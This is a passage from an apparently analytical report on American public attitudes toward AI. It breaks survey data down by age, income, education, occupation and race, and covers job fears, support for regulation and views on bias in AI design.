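The timing fits this explanation well. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. This 12-point rise was the largest in any age group. The share rose 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, 5 points among those 65 and over, and 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. The age groups ranked in the same order for changes in general concern about AI.

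Four age groups are too few to prove a connection, and any event that troubled young people most could produce the same ranking. The rise in job pessimism is also too small to explain the whole increase in concern. The share of young adults who felt more concerned than excited rose by 16 points over the same two years. Even if everyone who newly expected job losses had become more concerned than excited as a result, that would explain only 12 of those points. The other 4 could come from people who already expected job losses and began to take them more seriously.

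A more serious problem with the job-fears explanation is that people aged 30 to 49 are just as pessimistic about jobs. In June 2026, 74% of them expected fewer jobs. They also used chatbots about as often, with 34% using them daily in February, compared with 31% of adults under 30. Yet only 39% expected AI to harm society, 9 points fewer than among adults under 30. Job fears can explain this difference only if they matter more to people who are not yet established in their careers.

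Young people's answers about their own prospects are consistent with this:

- In Harvard's November survey, 26% called AI a major threat to their job prospects and 33% a minor one. The total of 59% was higher than for outsourcing to other countries (48%) or immigration (31%).
- In the same survey, 44% expected AI to take away opportunities from them and 14% expected it to create more. Another 41% thought it would make work less meaningful.
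- Among employed people in Gallup's survey, the share who thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year.

However, question wording makes some of these fears look more pressing than they are. Harvard asked people to rate AI as a possible threat, which brings the danger to mind. When it asked them to name the national issue that concerned them most, only 2% named jobs or unemployment. When it asked them to pick the most important economic issue from a list, 10% chose jobs and 37% chose inflation.

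### Whether the job fear matches events

Many young people believe that AI is already taking jobs. In the Axios poll, 27% thought that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses due to AI is smaller.

The 27% could reflect a very low rate of job loss even if every respondent were right. If each respondent would hear about job losses among 50 people, and 0.63% of people had lost a job to AI, the chance of knowing at least one person who had would be 1 − 0.9937⁵⁰, or about 27%. Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, since a dismissed worker often cannot tell whether the employer wanted to replace them with software or to cut costs.

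Employment studies give the fear some support. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, though total employment had not noticeably fallen.

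Canadian evidence is less supportive. According to Head Topics (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy may therefore explain part of the decline.

These studies suggest that AI may be making it harder to get certain first jobs, but not that it has caused mass unemployment. They cannot show whether most young adults are right to expect fewer jobs, because Pew asked about the next 20 years.

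### Loss of skills and creativity

Many young people worry that relying on AI will weaken their abilities. In September 2025, Pew Research Center found that 61% of young adults thought AI could harm people's ability to think creatively (TechSpot, 2026), and 43% thought it would make solving problems harder. This worry helps explain why people who use AI often may also distrust it, since only those who use it can become dependent on it.

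Young people have more at stake here than older people, who learned to write and reason before chatbots existed. The age differences in reported harm to creativity fit this idea. They are also unusual, since Gottfried and colleagues found that views of chatbots' effects on productivity and personal relationships differed little by age.

But the worry about thinking skills does not seem to have grown as quickly as the anger. In Gallup's survey, 42% thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information more than help it, and 38% thought the same about their ability to come up with new ideas. The figure for careful thinking was not significantly different from the year before, when fewer people were angry about AI. The worry therefore does not explain the sudden rise in anger well, although it could help explain why young people are more negative than older ones.

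Young people's belief in AI's benefits has changed more. In a year, the share who agreed that AI helps them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who agreed that it helps them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. Some of their growing distrust may therefore come from finding AI less useful than they had hoped, which would make its drawbacks harder to accept.

### Pressure to use AI at school and work

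People who feel pressured to use AI may well resent it. A student whose classmates use chatbots risks lower marks by working without one, and an employee may have to use whatever tools an employer chooses. If this pressure is common, high use is weak evidence that young people like AI.

Gallup's survey suggests that young people feel pressure to use AI. Among school pupils, 52% thought they would need to know how to use it in further education, up from 47% in 2025, and 48% thought they would need to know how to use it in their careers. Among employed respondents, 69% trusted work done without AI more, while 28% trusted work done with its help more. If employees in the larger group had to use AI, they would be producing work they trusted less.

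Cheating may add to the pressure. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these teens, 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. But only 10% said they did all or most of their own schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% had never used one for schoolwork.

Several findings count against pressure as the main explanation. Many young adults choose to use AI in their free time. In the February survey, 33% used chatbots for fun and 34% to make or edit images or videos, while 41% of those with jobs used them for work. Workers aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to use chatbots for their jobs (43%), but that age group was less negative about AI.

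The trend in schools is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The share of pupils whose school had rules about AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year. Where schools had a policy, the share of pupils who could use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Being allowed to use AI is different from being made to use it, but if school pressure caused most of the resentment, pupils should be angrier about AI than young adults who have left school. Pupils use AI more often than these young adults do, and fewer pupils expect it to damage learning.

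None of these surveys asked people whether they would still use AI if their classmates and colleagues stopped, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### Relationships and the environment

Young adults also fear that AI will make human connection harder to find. They are the age group most likely to use chatbots for personal matters. In February, 20% of adults under 30 used them for emotional support or advice, compared with 4% of people aged 50 to 64. For companionship, the figures were 7% and 2%.

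Young adults seem to have this fear more for other people than for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that few adults of any age thought chatbots affected their own relationships. This could explain why more young adults expect AI to harm society (48%) than expect it to harm them personally (37%). But without earlier figures on this fear, we cannot tell whether it contributed to the recent rise in concern.

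Young people differ more clearly from older ones in their concern about environmental damage. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Young voters and voters as a whole both worried most about false information and a loss of independent thinking. Young voters were far more concerned about AI's environmental impact, which voters as a whole ranked second to last among the risks, and gave less weight to cyberattacks, superintelligence and the loss of manual jobs.

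Many young people hope to work in offices, so the low ranking of manual jobs is consistent with their fear for their own careers. The ranking also shows that fears of catastrophe are unlikely to explain why young people are more negative than older people.

### General pessimism

Young people may distrust AI because they distrust most things. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Generation Lab, described the respondents to the Axios poll as "thumbs-down on everything" and suggested AI was an easy thing to blame. In that poll, 48% rated the economy poor, and 78% thought finding a job would be somewhat or very difficult.

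Other polls also find that young people are pessimistic. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) questioned 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 in March and April 2026. Only 15% trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time, and 69% felt more fearful than hopeful about America's future. Among students at four-year colleges, 70% expected their classmates to have difficulty finding a permanent job, although the question mentioned the state of the economy and not AI.

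General pessimism could make people expect bad outcomes from AI even if they had no particular complaint about it. It could also make specific risks seem more likely, since someone who distrusts both government and business has little reason to think either will prevent harm.

But young people's distrust is more selective than this explanation implies. In Harvard's November survey, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists and researchers to give reliable advice about vaccines, and 79% said the same of their own doctor. Their trust in AI also varied widely by task. And while they fear for the country, Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* (2026) describes Generation Z as generally optimistic about the future.

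The recent timing also gives little support to pessimism as the reason feelings about AI got so much worse between 2025 and 2026. Pessimism was already severe in November and had hardly changed by spring. In both Harvard surveys, 13% thought the country was heading in the right direction, and the share who expected to become better off than their parents was nearly the same (30% in November and 28% in spring). Five months is too short to rule out a longer decline, however.

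A survey could separate general pessimism from specific fears about AI by asking the same people about AI, the government, the economy and another new technology. If general pessimism explains young adults' distrust of AI, they should also be more negative than older adults about the other technology, and the age gap on AI should shrink among people with equal trust in institutions.

### What teenagers' views add

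Teenagers use chatbots about as much as young adults but are far more hopeful about AI. In September and October 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed teenagers whom the research firm Ipsos had recruited through parents on its survey panel. About three in ten used chatbots daily, a similar share to that among adults under 30 in a February 2026 survey. Both surveys asked about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

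| Answer | Ages 13–17, autumn 2025 (%) | Ages 18–29, February 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use chatbots | 64 | 66 |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 26 | 48 |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 31 | 14 |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 15 | 37 |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 36 | 20 |

The surveys used different panels and took place more than four months apart, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of 22 points in the negative answers. Gallup also found a milder version of the pattern within a single survey. School pupils were more likely than adults under 30 to use AI at least weekly (56% against 48%) and less likely to expect AI to make learning more difficult (74% against 83%, according to Route Fifty). The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core* reports that people aged 14 to 21 in the same survey were less anxious about AI than those aged 22 and over.

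Heavy use therefore does not by itself make young people distrust AI, and neither does encountering it at school. The job explanation better fits the difference between teenagers and young adults, because concern is higher among those old enough to be looking for work.

Teenagers who expect AI to harm society mention skills more often than jobs. When McClain and colleagues asked them to explain their answer in their own words, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, and 25% mentioned jobs. Young people may start to worry about skills while they are at school, and then also about jobs as they approach the labour market.

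Another possibility is a cohort effect, in which today's teenagers are more comfortable with AI because they grew up with it. The Up and Up points out that the oldest members of Generation Z didn't encounter AI at school, while the youngest were there when it arrived. By 2031, everyone in the teenage survey will be an adult, and pollsters will be able to check whether they are still hopeful.

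## Education, income and occupation

Upper-income Americans and those with degrees are more hopeful about AI than other Americans. Income is most closely linked to whether people expect AI to benefit them, education to whether they have an opinion about it, and occupation to whether they fear for their jobs. The three overlap, since graduates tend to earn more and do different kinds of work.

### Income

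Upper-income adults are the only income group in which more people expect AI to benefit them personally than to harm them. The table shows how people answered when Gottfried and colleagues asked them in February 2026 how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. The last two columns leave out people who were not sure.

| Income | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Equally positive and negative (%) | Not sure (%) | Positive, among those with an opinion (%) | Negative, among those with an opinion (%) |
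| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 17 | 32 | 23 | 27 | 24 | 44 |
| Middle | 22 | 32 | 28 | 16 | 27 | 39 |
| Upper | 34 | 24 | 31 | 11 | 38 | 27 |

The income groups are based on family income, adjusted for household size and local living costs. A family of three counts as middle income if it earns between about $51,900 and $155,600 a year. Someone with a low-paid job and a well-paid spouse can be in the upper-income group, so the figures do not show how people's own pay relates to their views.

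More than a quarter of lower-income adults were not sure, but this explains little of why so few of them expect to benefit. Leaving out unsure people narrows the gap between upper- and lower-income adults in positive forecasts only from 17 points to about 15, and widens the gap in negative forecasts from 8 points to 17.

Upper-income adults may be more positive about AI because they expect its benefits to go mainly to people who are already well off. Someone who owns shares gains if AI raises company profits, and a well-paid professional may gain from working faster. If so, the income gap should be larger in people's forecasts about themselves than in their forecasts about society, and it is. Upper-income adults are 17 percentage points more likely than lower-income adults to expect a positive effect on themselves, but only 9 points more likely to expect one on society.

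In the United States, 34% of upper-income adults expect AI to benefit them, but only 23% expect it to benefit society, so at least 11% expect to gain from AI without expecting society to. The gap is smaller among lower-income adults, of whom 17% expect to benefit and 14% expect society to. Lippert reports pessimism across 37 countries about AI's effect on economic inequality.

Another possibility is that well-off people expect good things for themselves in general. The February survey asked only about AI, so it cannot rule this out.

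Knowledge of AI explains much less of the income gap. Upper-income adults are more likely than lower-income adults to have heard a lot about AI (60% against 44%) and to use chatbots (66% against 41%). People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect to benefit from it than those who had heard a little (29% against 17%), but equally likely to expect to be harmed (31%). If income mattered only because of how much people had heard, about 24% of upper-income and 22% of lower-income adults would expect to benefit, compared with the actual figures of 34% and 17%.

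### Education

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by level of education. Respondents answered the concerned-or-excited question and separately rated AI's benefits and risks for society.

| Education | More concerned than excited (%) | Benefits high (%) | Not sure of benefits (%) | Risks high (%) | Not sure of risks (%) | Benefits high, among those with an opinion (%) | Risks high, among those with an opinion (%) |
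| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postgraduate degree | 43 | 33 | 7 | 61 | 5 | 35 | 65 |
| Bachelor's degree | 46 | 32 | 8 | 62 | 5 | 35 | 65 |
| Some college | 53 | 23 | 15 | 60 | 9 | 27 | 67 |
| High school or less | 54 | 20 | 22 | 51 | 17 | 26 | 62 |

Among people with an opinion, 65% of those with postgraduate degrees and 62% of those with a high school diploma or less rate the risks of AI as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people who are unsure are included, those with more education see more risk, almost entirely because they are less often unsure. People with more education also see more benefit in AI, and excluding people who are unsure narrows that gap only from 13 points to about 9.

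A simple explanation for this result is that education makes people more likely to have a view of AI's risks without making that view much more negative or positive. Two popular explanations fit the result less well. If education made people more aware of specific harms, such as false information or biased decisions, graduates with an opinion should see more risk than other people with an opinion, whereas they should see less if knowledge reduced fear. Both effects could exist and cancel each other out, but that explanation is more complicated.

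Graduates see the same risks from AI as other people but greater benefits, so they are less likely to feel more concerned than excited.

Contact with AI may explain part of the education gap in concern. Of people with postgraduate degrees, 46% think they interact with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of people with a high school diploma or less. Among people who interact with AI several times a day, 42% are more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who do so less than several times a week. If education affected concern only through frequency of contact, the gap between the most and least educated groups would be about 6 points, roughly half the actual gap of 11 points. Contact explains less of the gap than this if some people avoid AI because it worries them.

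Biały and colleagues conclude from their review that the effects of education and socioeconomic status on attitudes to AI also depend on what the AI is used for. In the June 2025 survey, 85% of people with postgraduate degrees thought AI should have a role in developing new medicines, compared with 52% of people with a high school diploma or less. For weather forecasting, the figures were 88% and 62%. But majorities at every level of education thought AI should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

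### Hope and the wish for rules

People can expect great benefits from AI and still want governments to regulate it, just as they can enjoy flying and want strict safety rules for aircraft. This can be common only if people can be hopeful about AI and worried about it at the same time.

Kennedy and colleagues' figures suggest that people's ratings of AI's benefits and risks are almost unrelated. A quarter of adults rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both the benefits and the risks as high. So about 60% of people who saw high benefits also saw high risks, compared with about 56% of everyone else.

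More educated people are also more likely to want greater control over how AI is used in their own lives. This was true of 69% of people with postgraduate degrees and 51% of people with a high school diploma or less. Much of this gap again comes from uncertainty, since 31% of the least educated group were not sure. Excluding people who were not sure, the figures are 82% and 75%. People who want more personal control may not want government regulation, since they might only want a button that turns off AI features.

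For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The participants belonged to opt-in panels run by the company Dynata, which set quotas for age, gender and education. They rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

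The table gives the adjusted gaps from the researchers' regression, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle education | Low education | +0.50 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| Middle income | Low income | +0.39 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Managers and professionals | People not in the labour force | −0.08 (not significant) |
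| Skilled non-manual workers | People not in the labour force | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Manual workers | People not in the labour force | −0.09 (not significant) |

The education figures are gaps between people who live in the same country and have the same income level, type of occupation, age group and gender. The regression also holds constant their political ideology, knowledge of AI, view of AI's risk, and trust in government and technology firms. The income and occupation figures are calculated the same way, with education held constant. The model adds the gaps together, so it predicts that someone with high education and high income will score 1.28 points higher than an otherwise similar person with low education and low income.

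In this study, low education means not completing upper secondary education, and high education means having at least a bachelor's degree. Graduates score only 0.16 points above people with middle education, so most of the education gap is between people who did not finish secondary school and everyone else. Americans with only a high school diploma are in the middle group in this study but in the lowest group in Kennedy and colleagues' survey.

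The low-education group is also small, at 7% of the American sample (about 150 people) and 3% of the British one. Weighting makes some of its members count about 16 times as much as an average respondent in Britain and 17 times as much in India. People with little schooling who join online survey panels may differ from those who don't, and weighting by education cannot correct for that.

Uncertainty could also explain some of the gap. The question had no "don't know" option, so people without a view probably chose the midpoint, 4. Suppose that 17% of the least educated and 5% of the most educated had no view, as with AI's risks in the American survey, and that everyone else in both groups averaged 5.5. The most educated group would score about 0.18 points higher, roughly a quarter of the 0.66-point gap. Careless answers could have a similar effect if they were more common among people with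 less education. About 39% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers repeated their analysis of a separate experiment without these people, but did not do the same for the regression.

The regression controls for perceived risk, so differences in perceived risk cannot explain the education gap. Support for regulation also depends little on thinking AI is dangerous. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the correlation between perceived risk and support was only 0.11, so perceived risk alone accounts for about 1% of the variation in support. Many people who see AI as an opportunity must also want it regulated.

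On average, more educated people are therefore probably both more hopeful about AI and more in favour of regulating it. However, the evidence on hope comes from a probability-based panel of Americans, while the evidence on regulation comes from opt-in panels in seven countries. A stronger test would compare both attitudes by education among the same people.

Among people with similar education and income, occupation made almost no difference to support for regulation. The researchers suggest that people in all kinds of jobs share concerns about losing work to AI, but the question did not mention jobs. Holding education and income constant also removes much of what separates a typical manager from a typical manual worker, so the result does not show that managers and manual workers as a whole give similar answers.

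### What kind of regulation

A person who agrees that AI requires regulation may want strict safety tests or simply clear rules for companies to follow. Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment to find out what people wanted regulation to do. Each participant saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

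- They aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each affected people's choices. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 points. Having governments instead of firms write the rules raised it by about 3 points.

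The researchers then compared an elite group of 1,632 people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the elite group, and the preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

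Much of the gap on safety is probably a composition effect. The comparison pools all seven countries, and people with high education and high incomes are most common in the Indian and Chinese samples. The preference for safety is also weakest in those two countries, at 3 points in India and 1 point in China, compared with 22 in the United Kingdom.

The study's country-level figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If education and income were unrelated within each country, and everyone had their country's average preference, the elite group's preference for safety would still be about 5 to 7 points weaker. The same calculation accounts for at most about 2 points of the 8.6-point difference on government rules. The clearest difference is therefore over who should write the rules. People who prefer government rules may still be hopeful about AI, since someone can expect great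 benefits from it and not trust companies to police themselves.

Knowledge of AI shows a similar pattern. The survey included three factual questions, one of which required people to recognise Anthropic as an AI company. The roughly 23% of people who answered all three correctly scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation. They also preferred government rules more strongly than other people did, but their preference for safety over innovation was about the same.

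### Graduates' fear for their jobs

Earlier automation mainly threatened manual and routine work, but generative AI can also write reports, analyse documents and produce code. The Columbian notes that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to how employers could automate highly skilled office work. The OECD's measure of job exposure supports this view, as it is highest for some professionals and executives. If exposure causes worry, graduates should have become more anxious about their jobs after 2022.

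In 2023, Gallup found that 20% of American workers with degrees worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up from 8% in 2021. The figure for workers without degrees was almost unchanged at 24%. Lydia Saad, Gallup's director of US social research, told Marketplace (2023) that the increase was almost entirely among graduates. Workers without degrees had been the more worried group for as long as Gallup had asked the question.

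A 12-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each survey included only 300 graduates. Saad called ChatGPT the "obvious catalyst" in Axios' *New office lingo* (2023). The timing fits this explanation, as does the lack of change among workers without degrees. But Gallup asked about technology in general, so its figures do not show how many of these graduates were thinking of AI.

Higher-paid workers still worried less. In the same 2023 survey, 27% of workers earning less than $100,000 worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 17% of those earning more, according to HR Dive. That 10-point gap was larger than the gap between workers with and without degrees, which was only 4 points and could be due to chance in a survey of just over 1,000 workers. Worry also rose from 17% to almost 30% among workers aged 18 to 34. Young graduates who do not yet earn much may therefore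 account for much of the increase, but separate figures for age, income and education cannot confirm this.

In a May survey, CNBC (2026) found that AI made 25% of workers with degrees feel less secure in their jobs, compared with 16% of workers without degrees. This does not prove that graduates have become the more worried group since 2023, because CNBC asked specifically about AI, while Gallup's earlier question also covered other technology. A warehouse worker who fears being replaced by a conveyor system would count as worried in Gallup's survey but not necessarily in CNBC's.

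Workers' industry made more difference than whether they had a degree. In the CNBC survey, AI made 37% of technology workers feel less secure, compared with 25% of workers in finance and business services and 9% of those in construction and skilled trades. We would expect this order if people whose jobs are more exposed to AI feel less secure. The 28-point gap between technology and construction is about three times the gap between workers with and without degrees.

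Fear of losing work to AI has grown as more people use it. In February 2026, about 18% of American workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY's account of a Gallup poll. In studies of workers between 2023 and early 2026, Gallup found that frequent AI users were more afraid of being displaced, except those who worked under well-structured management practices.

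These findings seem to conflict with the lower general concern among frequent users. One explanation is that people who use AI at work tend to have jobs that it can partly do. By using it, they may learn both how helpful it is and how much of their work it could take over. In the CNBC survey, 24% of people who used AI daily or weekly said it made them feel less secure in their jobs, while 27% said it made them feel more secure.

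Lack of knowledge also does little to explain why some workers avoid AI. Sanders (2026) reports that many workers who do not use it prefer to work without it, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about data privacy.

Graduates' fear for their jobs has not made them more worried about AI in general than other people. In June 2025, they were still 7 to 11 percentage points less likely than people without degrees to feel more concerned than excited. Their job fears also cannot explain much of the national rise in concern. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. If graduates with jobs make up about a quarter of adults, a 12-point rise in job worry among them could account for only about 3 of those 15 points. Concern also rose by 18 points over the same period among people aged 65 and over, most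 of whom did not have jobs.

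## Race and ethnicity

Asian Americans are the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expect AI to benefit them than to harm them. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how members of each group expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years. The last two columns leave out people who were not sure.

| Group | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Equally positive and negative (%) | Not sure (%) | Positive, among those with an opinion (%) | Negative, among those with an opinion (%) |
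| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 21 | 33 | 27 | 18 | 26 | 41 |
| Hispanic | 23 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 31 | 35 |
| Black | 20 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 36 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 41 | 20 | 29 | 10 | 46 | 22 |

Among Asian adults, positive answers exceed negative ones by 21 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a lead of more than about 8 points. Asian adults still differ from other groups after the researchers account for gender, age, income and education. They report no such adjustment for the smaller gaps between white, Black and Hispanic adults.

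White adults are 7 points more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to expect AI to harm them. This is partly because Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to be unsure. Among people with an opinion, the gap is about 5 or 6 points, which is close to what chance could produce. White adults are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

In the same survey, 48% of Black, 47% of Hispanic and 46% of white adults had heard a lot about AI, so how much they have heard does not explain why Black and Hispanic adults are more often unsure. Income is a better explanation, since lower-income adults are also unsure more often. But 27% of both Black adults and lower-income adults were unsure, so income alone would explain the figure for Black adults only if nearly all of them had lower incomes.

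The groups agree more about speed, with majorities of all four thinking that AI is advancing too quickly.

### Limits of the Asian sample

The figures for Asian adults cover only those who speak English well enough to take the survey. Those left out are probably older and poorer than other Asian adults, which would make them less hopeful about AI. But many are also recent immigrants, some from countries where people worry little about AI, so it is unclear which way their absence skews the figures. Interviewing in more languages would help. AP-NORC (2026) describes a survey of Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders that offered interviews in Mandarin and Cantonese as well as English, though it was about charitable giving.

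Repeating the survey is a limited check on the results for Asian adults, because many of the same people probably answered both times. To reach enough Asian adults, Kennedy and colleagues in June 2025 and Gottfried and colleagues in February 2026 both invited every Asian member of Pew's panel. If the Asian adults who join the panel are unusually keen on technology, every survey of the panel will have the same bias.

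The category is also broad. Adults of Indian, Chinese, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese origin may differ a good deal. But 554 interviews are too few to compare them, because a subgroup of 100 people would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

### Change since 2024

Pew Research Center asked similar questions in August 2024. The first two columns of the table compare 2024 expectations for "the U.S." with 2026 expectations for "society." The last two columns show answers to the concerned-or-excited question.

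| Group | Negative effect on the country, August 2024 (%) | Negative effect on society, February 2026 (%) | More concerned than excited, August 2024 (%) | More concerned than excited, June 2025 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 38 | 43 | 54 | 52 |
| Hispanic | 30 | 36 | 47 | 47 |
| Black | 28 | 35 | 47 | 51 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 19 | 24 | 28 | – |

Negative expectations rose by 5 to 7 points in every group, including Asian adults, so the gaps between groups barely changed.

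The gap in concern between white and Black adults shrank from 7 points to 1, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The table has no 2025 figure for Asian adults because the three percentages in Kennedy and colleagues' chart add up to 112, so at least one is wrong. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the June 2026 results only for all adults and by age.

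In 2024, 48% of Asian adults felt equally excited and concerned about AI, while 24% felt more excited than concerned.

### Whose views AI designers consider

People's general outlook on AI may be only weakly related to whether they think it treats people fairly. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked how well AI designers take into account the experiences and views of different groups. In the table, "well" combines "very well" and "somewhat well".

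| Group answering | White adults' views considered well (%) | Own group's views considered well (%) | Own group's views not considered well (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 36 | 36 | 22 |
| Hispanic | 48 | 23 | 37 |
| Black | 47 | 16 | 46 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 57 | 35 | 33 |

The share of Black adults who thought AI designers consider white people's views well was 31 percentage points higher than the share who thought this of Black people's views. The equivalent gap was 25 points among Hispanic adults and 22 among Asian adults. Asian adults were hopeful about AI even though many thought its designers consider white people's views more.

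Among Black adults, 46% thought AI designers neglect Black people's views, compared with 37% of white adults. White adults were more often unsure (45% against 37%), so the gap was smaller among people with an opinion, at 74% of Black adults and 69% of white adults.

Among the AI experts surveyed, who were conference authors and presenters, 73% thought AI designers consider white adults' views well, and 27% thought the same of Black adults' views. Half of these experts were Asian, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. The roughly 20 Black experts were too few to report their views separately.

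Since 2021, Americans as a whole have become more sceptical of AI designers. The share who thought designers do a good job of considering Black adults' views fell from 25% to 19%, and the share who thought this about white adults' views fell from 48% to 40%. The change therefore looks more like a general loss of confidence than a growing awareness of racial bias.

### Hiring, and the hope that AI is fairer

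Software that screens job applicants could be fairer than a prejudiced manager because it can apply the same standard to everyone. But it could also reproduce the manager's prejudices if a company trains it on past hiring decisions. Which outcome people expect depends partly on how biased they think human employers are.

In *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), Pew Research Center asked people who considered racial bias in hiring a problem whether AI could reduce it or would make it worse. According to Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, 47% of Black adults in this group thought AI could reduce the bias, compared with 54% of white and Hispanic adults and 64% of Asian adults. One in five Black adults thought AI would make the bias worse, compared with 13% of adults overall.

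Black adults were thus the most sceptical group, but more than twice as many of them expected AI to reduce bias as expected it to make bias worse. The results can overstate their scepticism, because the question left out people who did not see bias as a problem. If, for example, nine in ten Black adults and seven in ten white adults saw a problem, then 42% of all Black adults and 38% of all white adults would have expected AI to reduce it.

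Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers* reports that roughly nine in ten Black adults considered racial bias a problem in performance evaluations, and 56% considered it a major one.

This evidence is from 2023, when far fewer people had used AI. Views on AI in hiring may also poorly predict views on police use of facial recognition, where a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest.

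The 2026 figures on health care measure use of AI rather than opinions about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 39% of Asian adults used chatbots for medical advice, compared with 23% of Hispanic, 21% of Black and 18% of white adults. The difference between Black and white adults could be due to chance. Someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about a rash may still object to an insurer or hospital using AI to decide on treatment.

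### Support for rules against discrimination

In May 2026, The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition that campaigns for rules on AI, surveyed 1,000 adults online, with additional samples of 100 Black, 100 Latino, 100 Asian American and Pacific Islander, and 100 Indigenous adults. It asked about two requirements for AI that helps decide who gets jobs, loans and housing. One would make companies prove that their systems do not discriminate. The other would require tests for racial and gender bias before anyone uses the systems.

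| Group | Strongly favour proof (%) | Favour proof, in all (%) | Strongly favour testing (%) | Favour testing, in all (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 50 | 75 | 47 | 67 |
| Latino | 55 | 69 | 57 | 69 |
| Black | 62 | 81 | 53 | 69 |
| Asian American | 39 | 63 | 32 | 59 |
| Indigenous | 51 | 76 | 39 | 57 |

Majorities of every group favour both rules, but strength of support is more informative because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose preventing discrimination. Black adults were 23 percentage points more likely than Asian adults to strongly favour requiring proof. Even with only 100 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points.

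The 12-point gap between Black and white adults is less certain. If the survey included about 600 white adults and 100 Black adults, chance could produce a gap of up to about 11 points, and weighting would raise that limit. Party may also explain much of the gap. Strong support was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, so if the share of Democrats was 40 points higher among Black adults than among white adults, and the share of Republicans 40 points lower, party alone would account for 8 of the 12 points.

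The survey gives little reason to attribute Asian adults' weaker support for testing to their hopes for AI. People who expected AI to help them were more likely to favour testing (74%) than people who expected it to harm them (68%). Support was lowest, at 50%, among people who expected neither.

These questions are about discrimination, so they don't show whether racial groups differ over other kinds of regulation, such as safety tests for powerful systems. The closest evidence comes from Kennedy and colleagues, who found that 66% of white adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, compared with 51% to 53% of the other groups. Black and Hispanic adults were more often unsure, but the gap is still about 12 points when unsure respondents are excluded. Asian adults were the most likely to be comfortable with the control they had (30%, compared with 14% of white adults).

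### Why Asian adults are more hopeful

Immigration history could explain some of Asian adults' optimism. Many of them, or their parents, came from countries where people worry less about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 16% of people in South Korea and 19% in India were more concerned than excited, compared with half of Americans. The share of Asian Americans who felt this way in August 2024 was in between, at 28%, as we would expect if people keep some of the attitudes of the country their family left.

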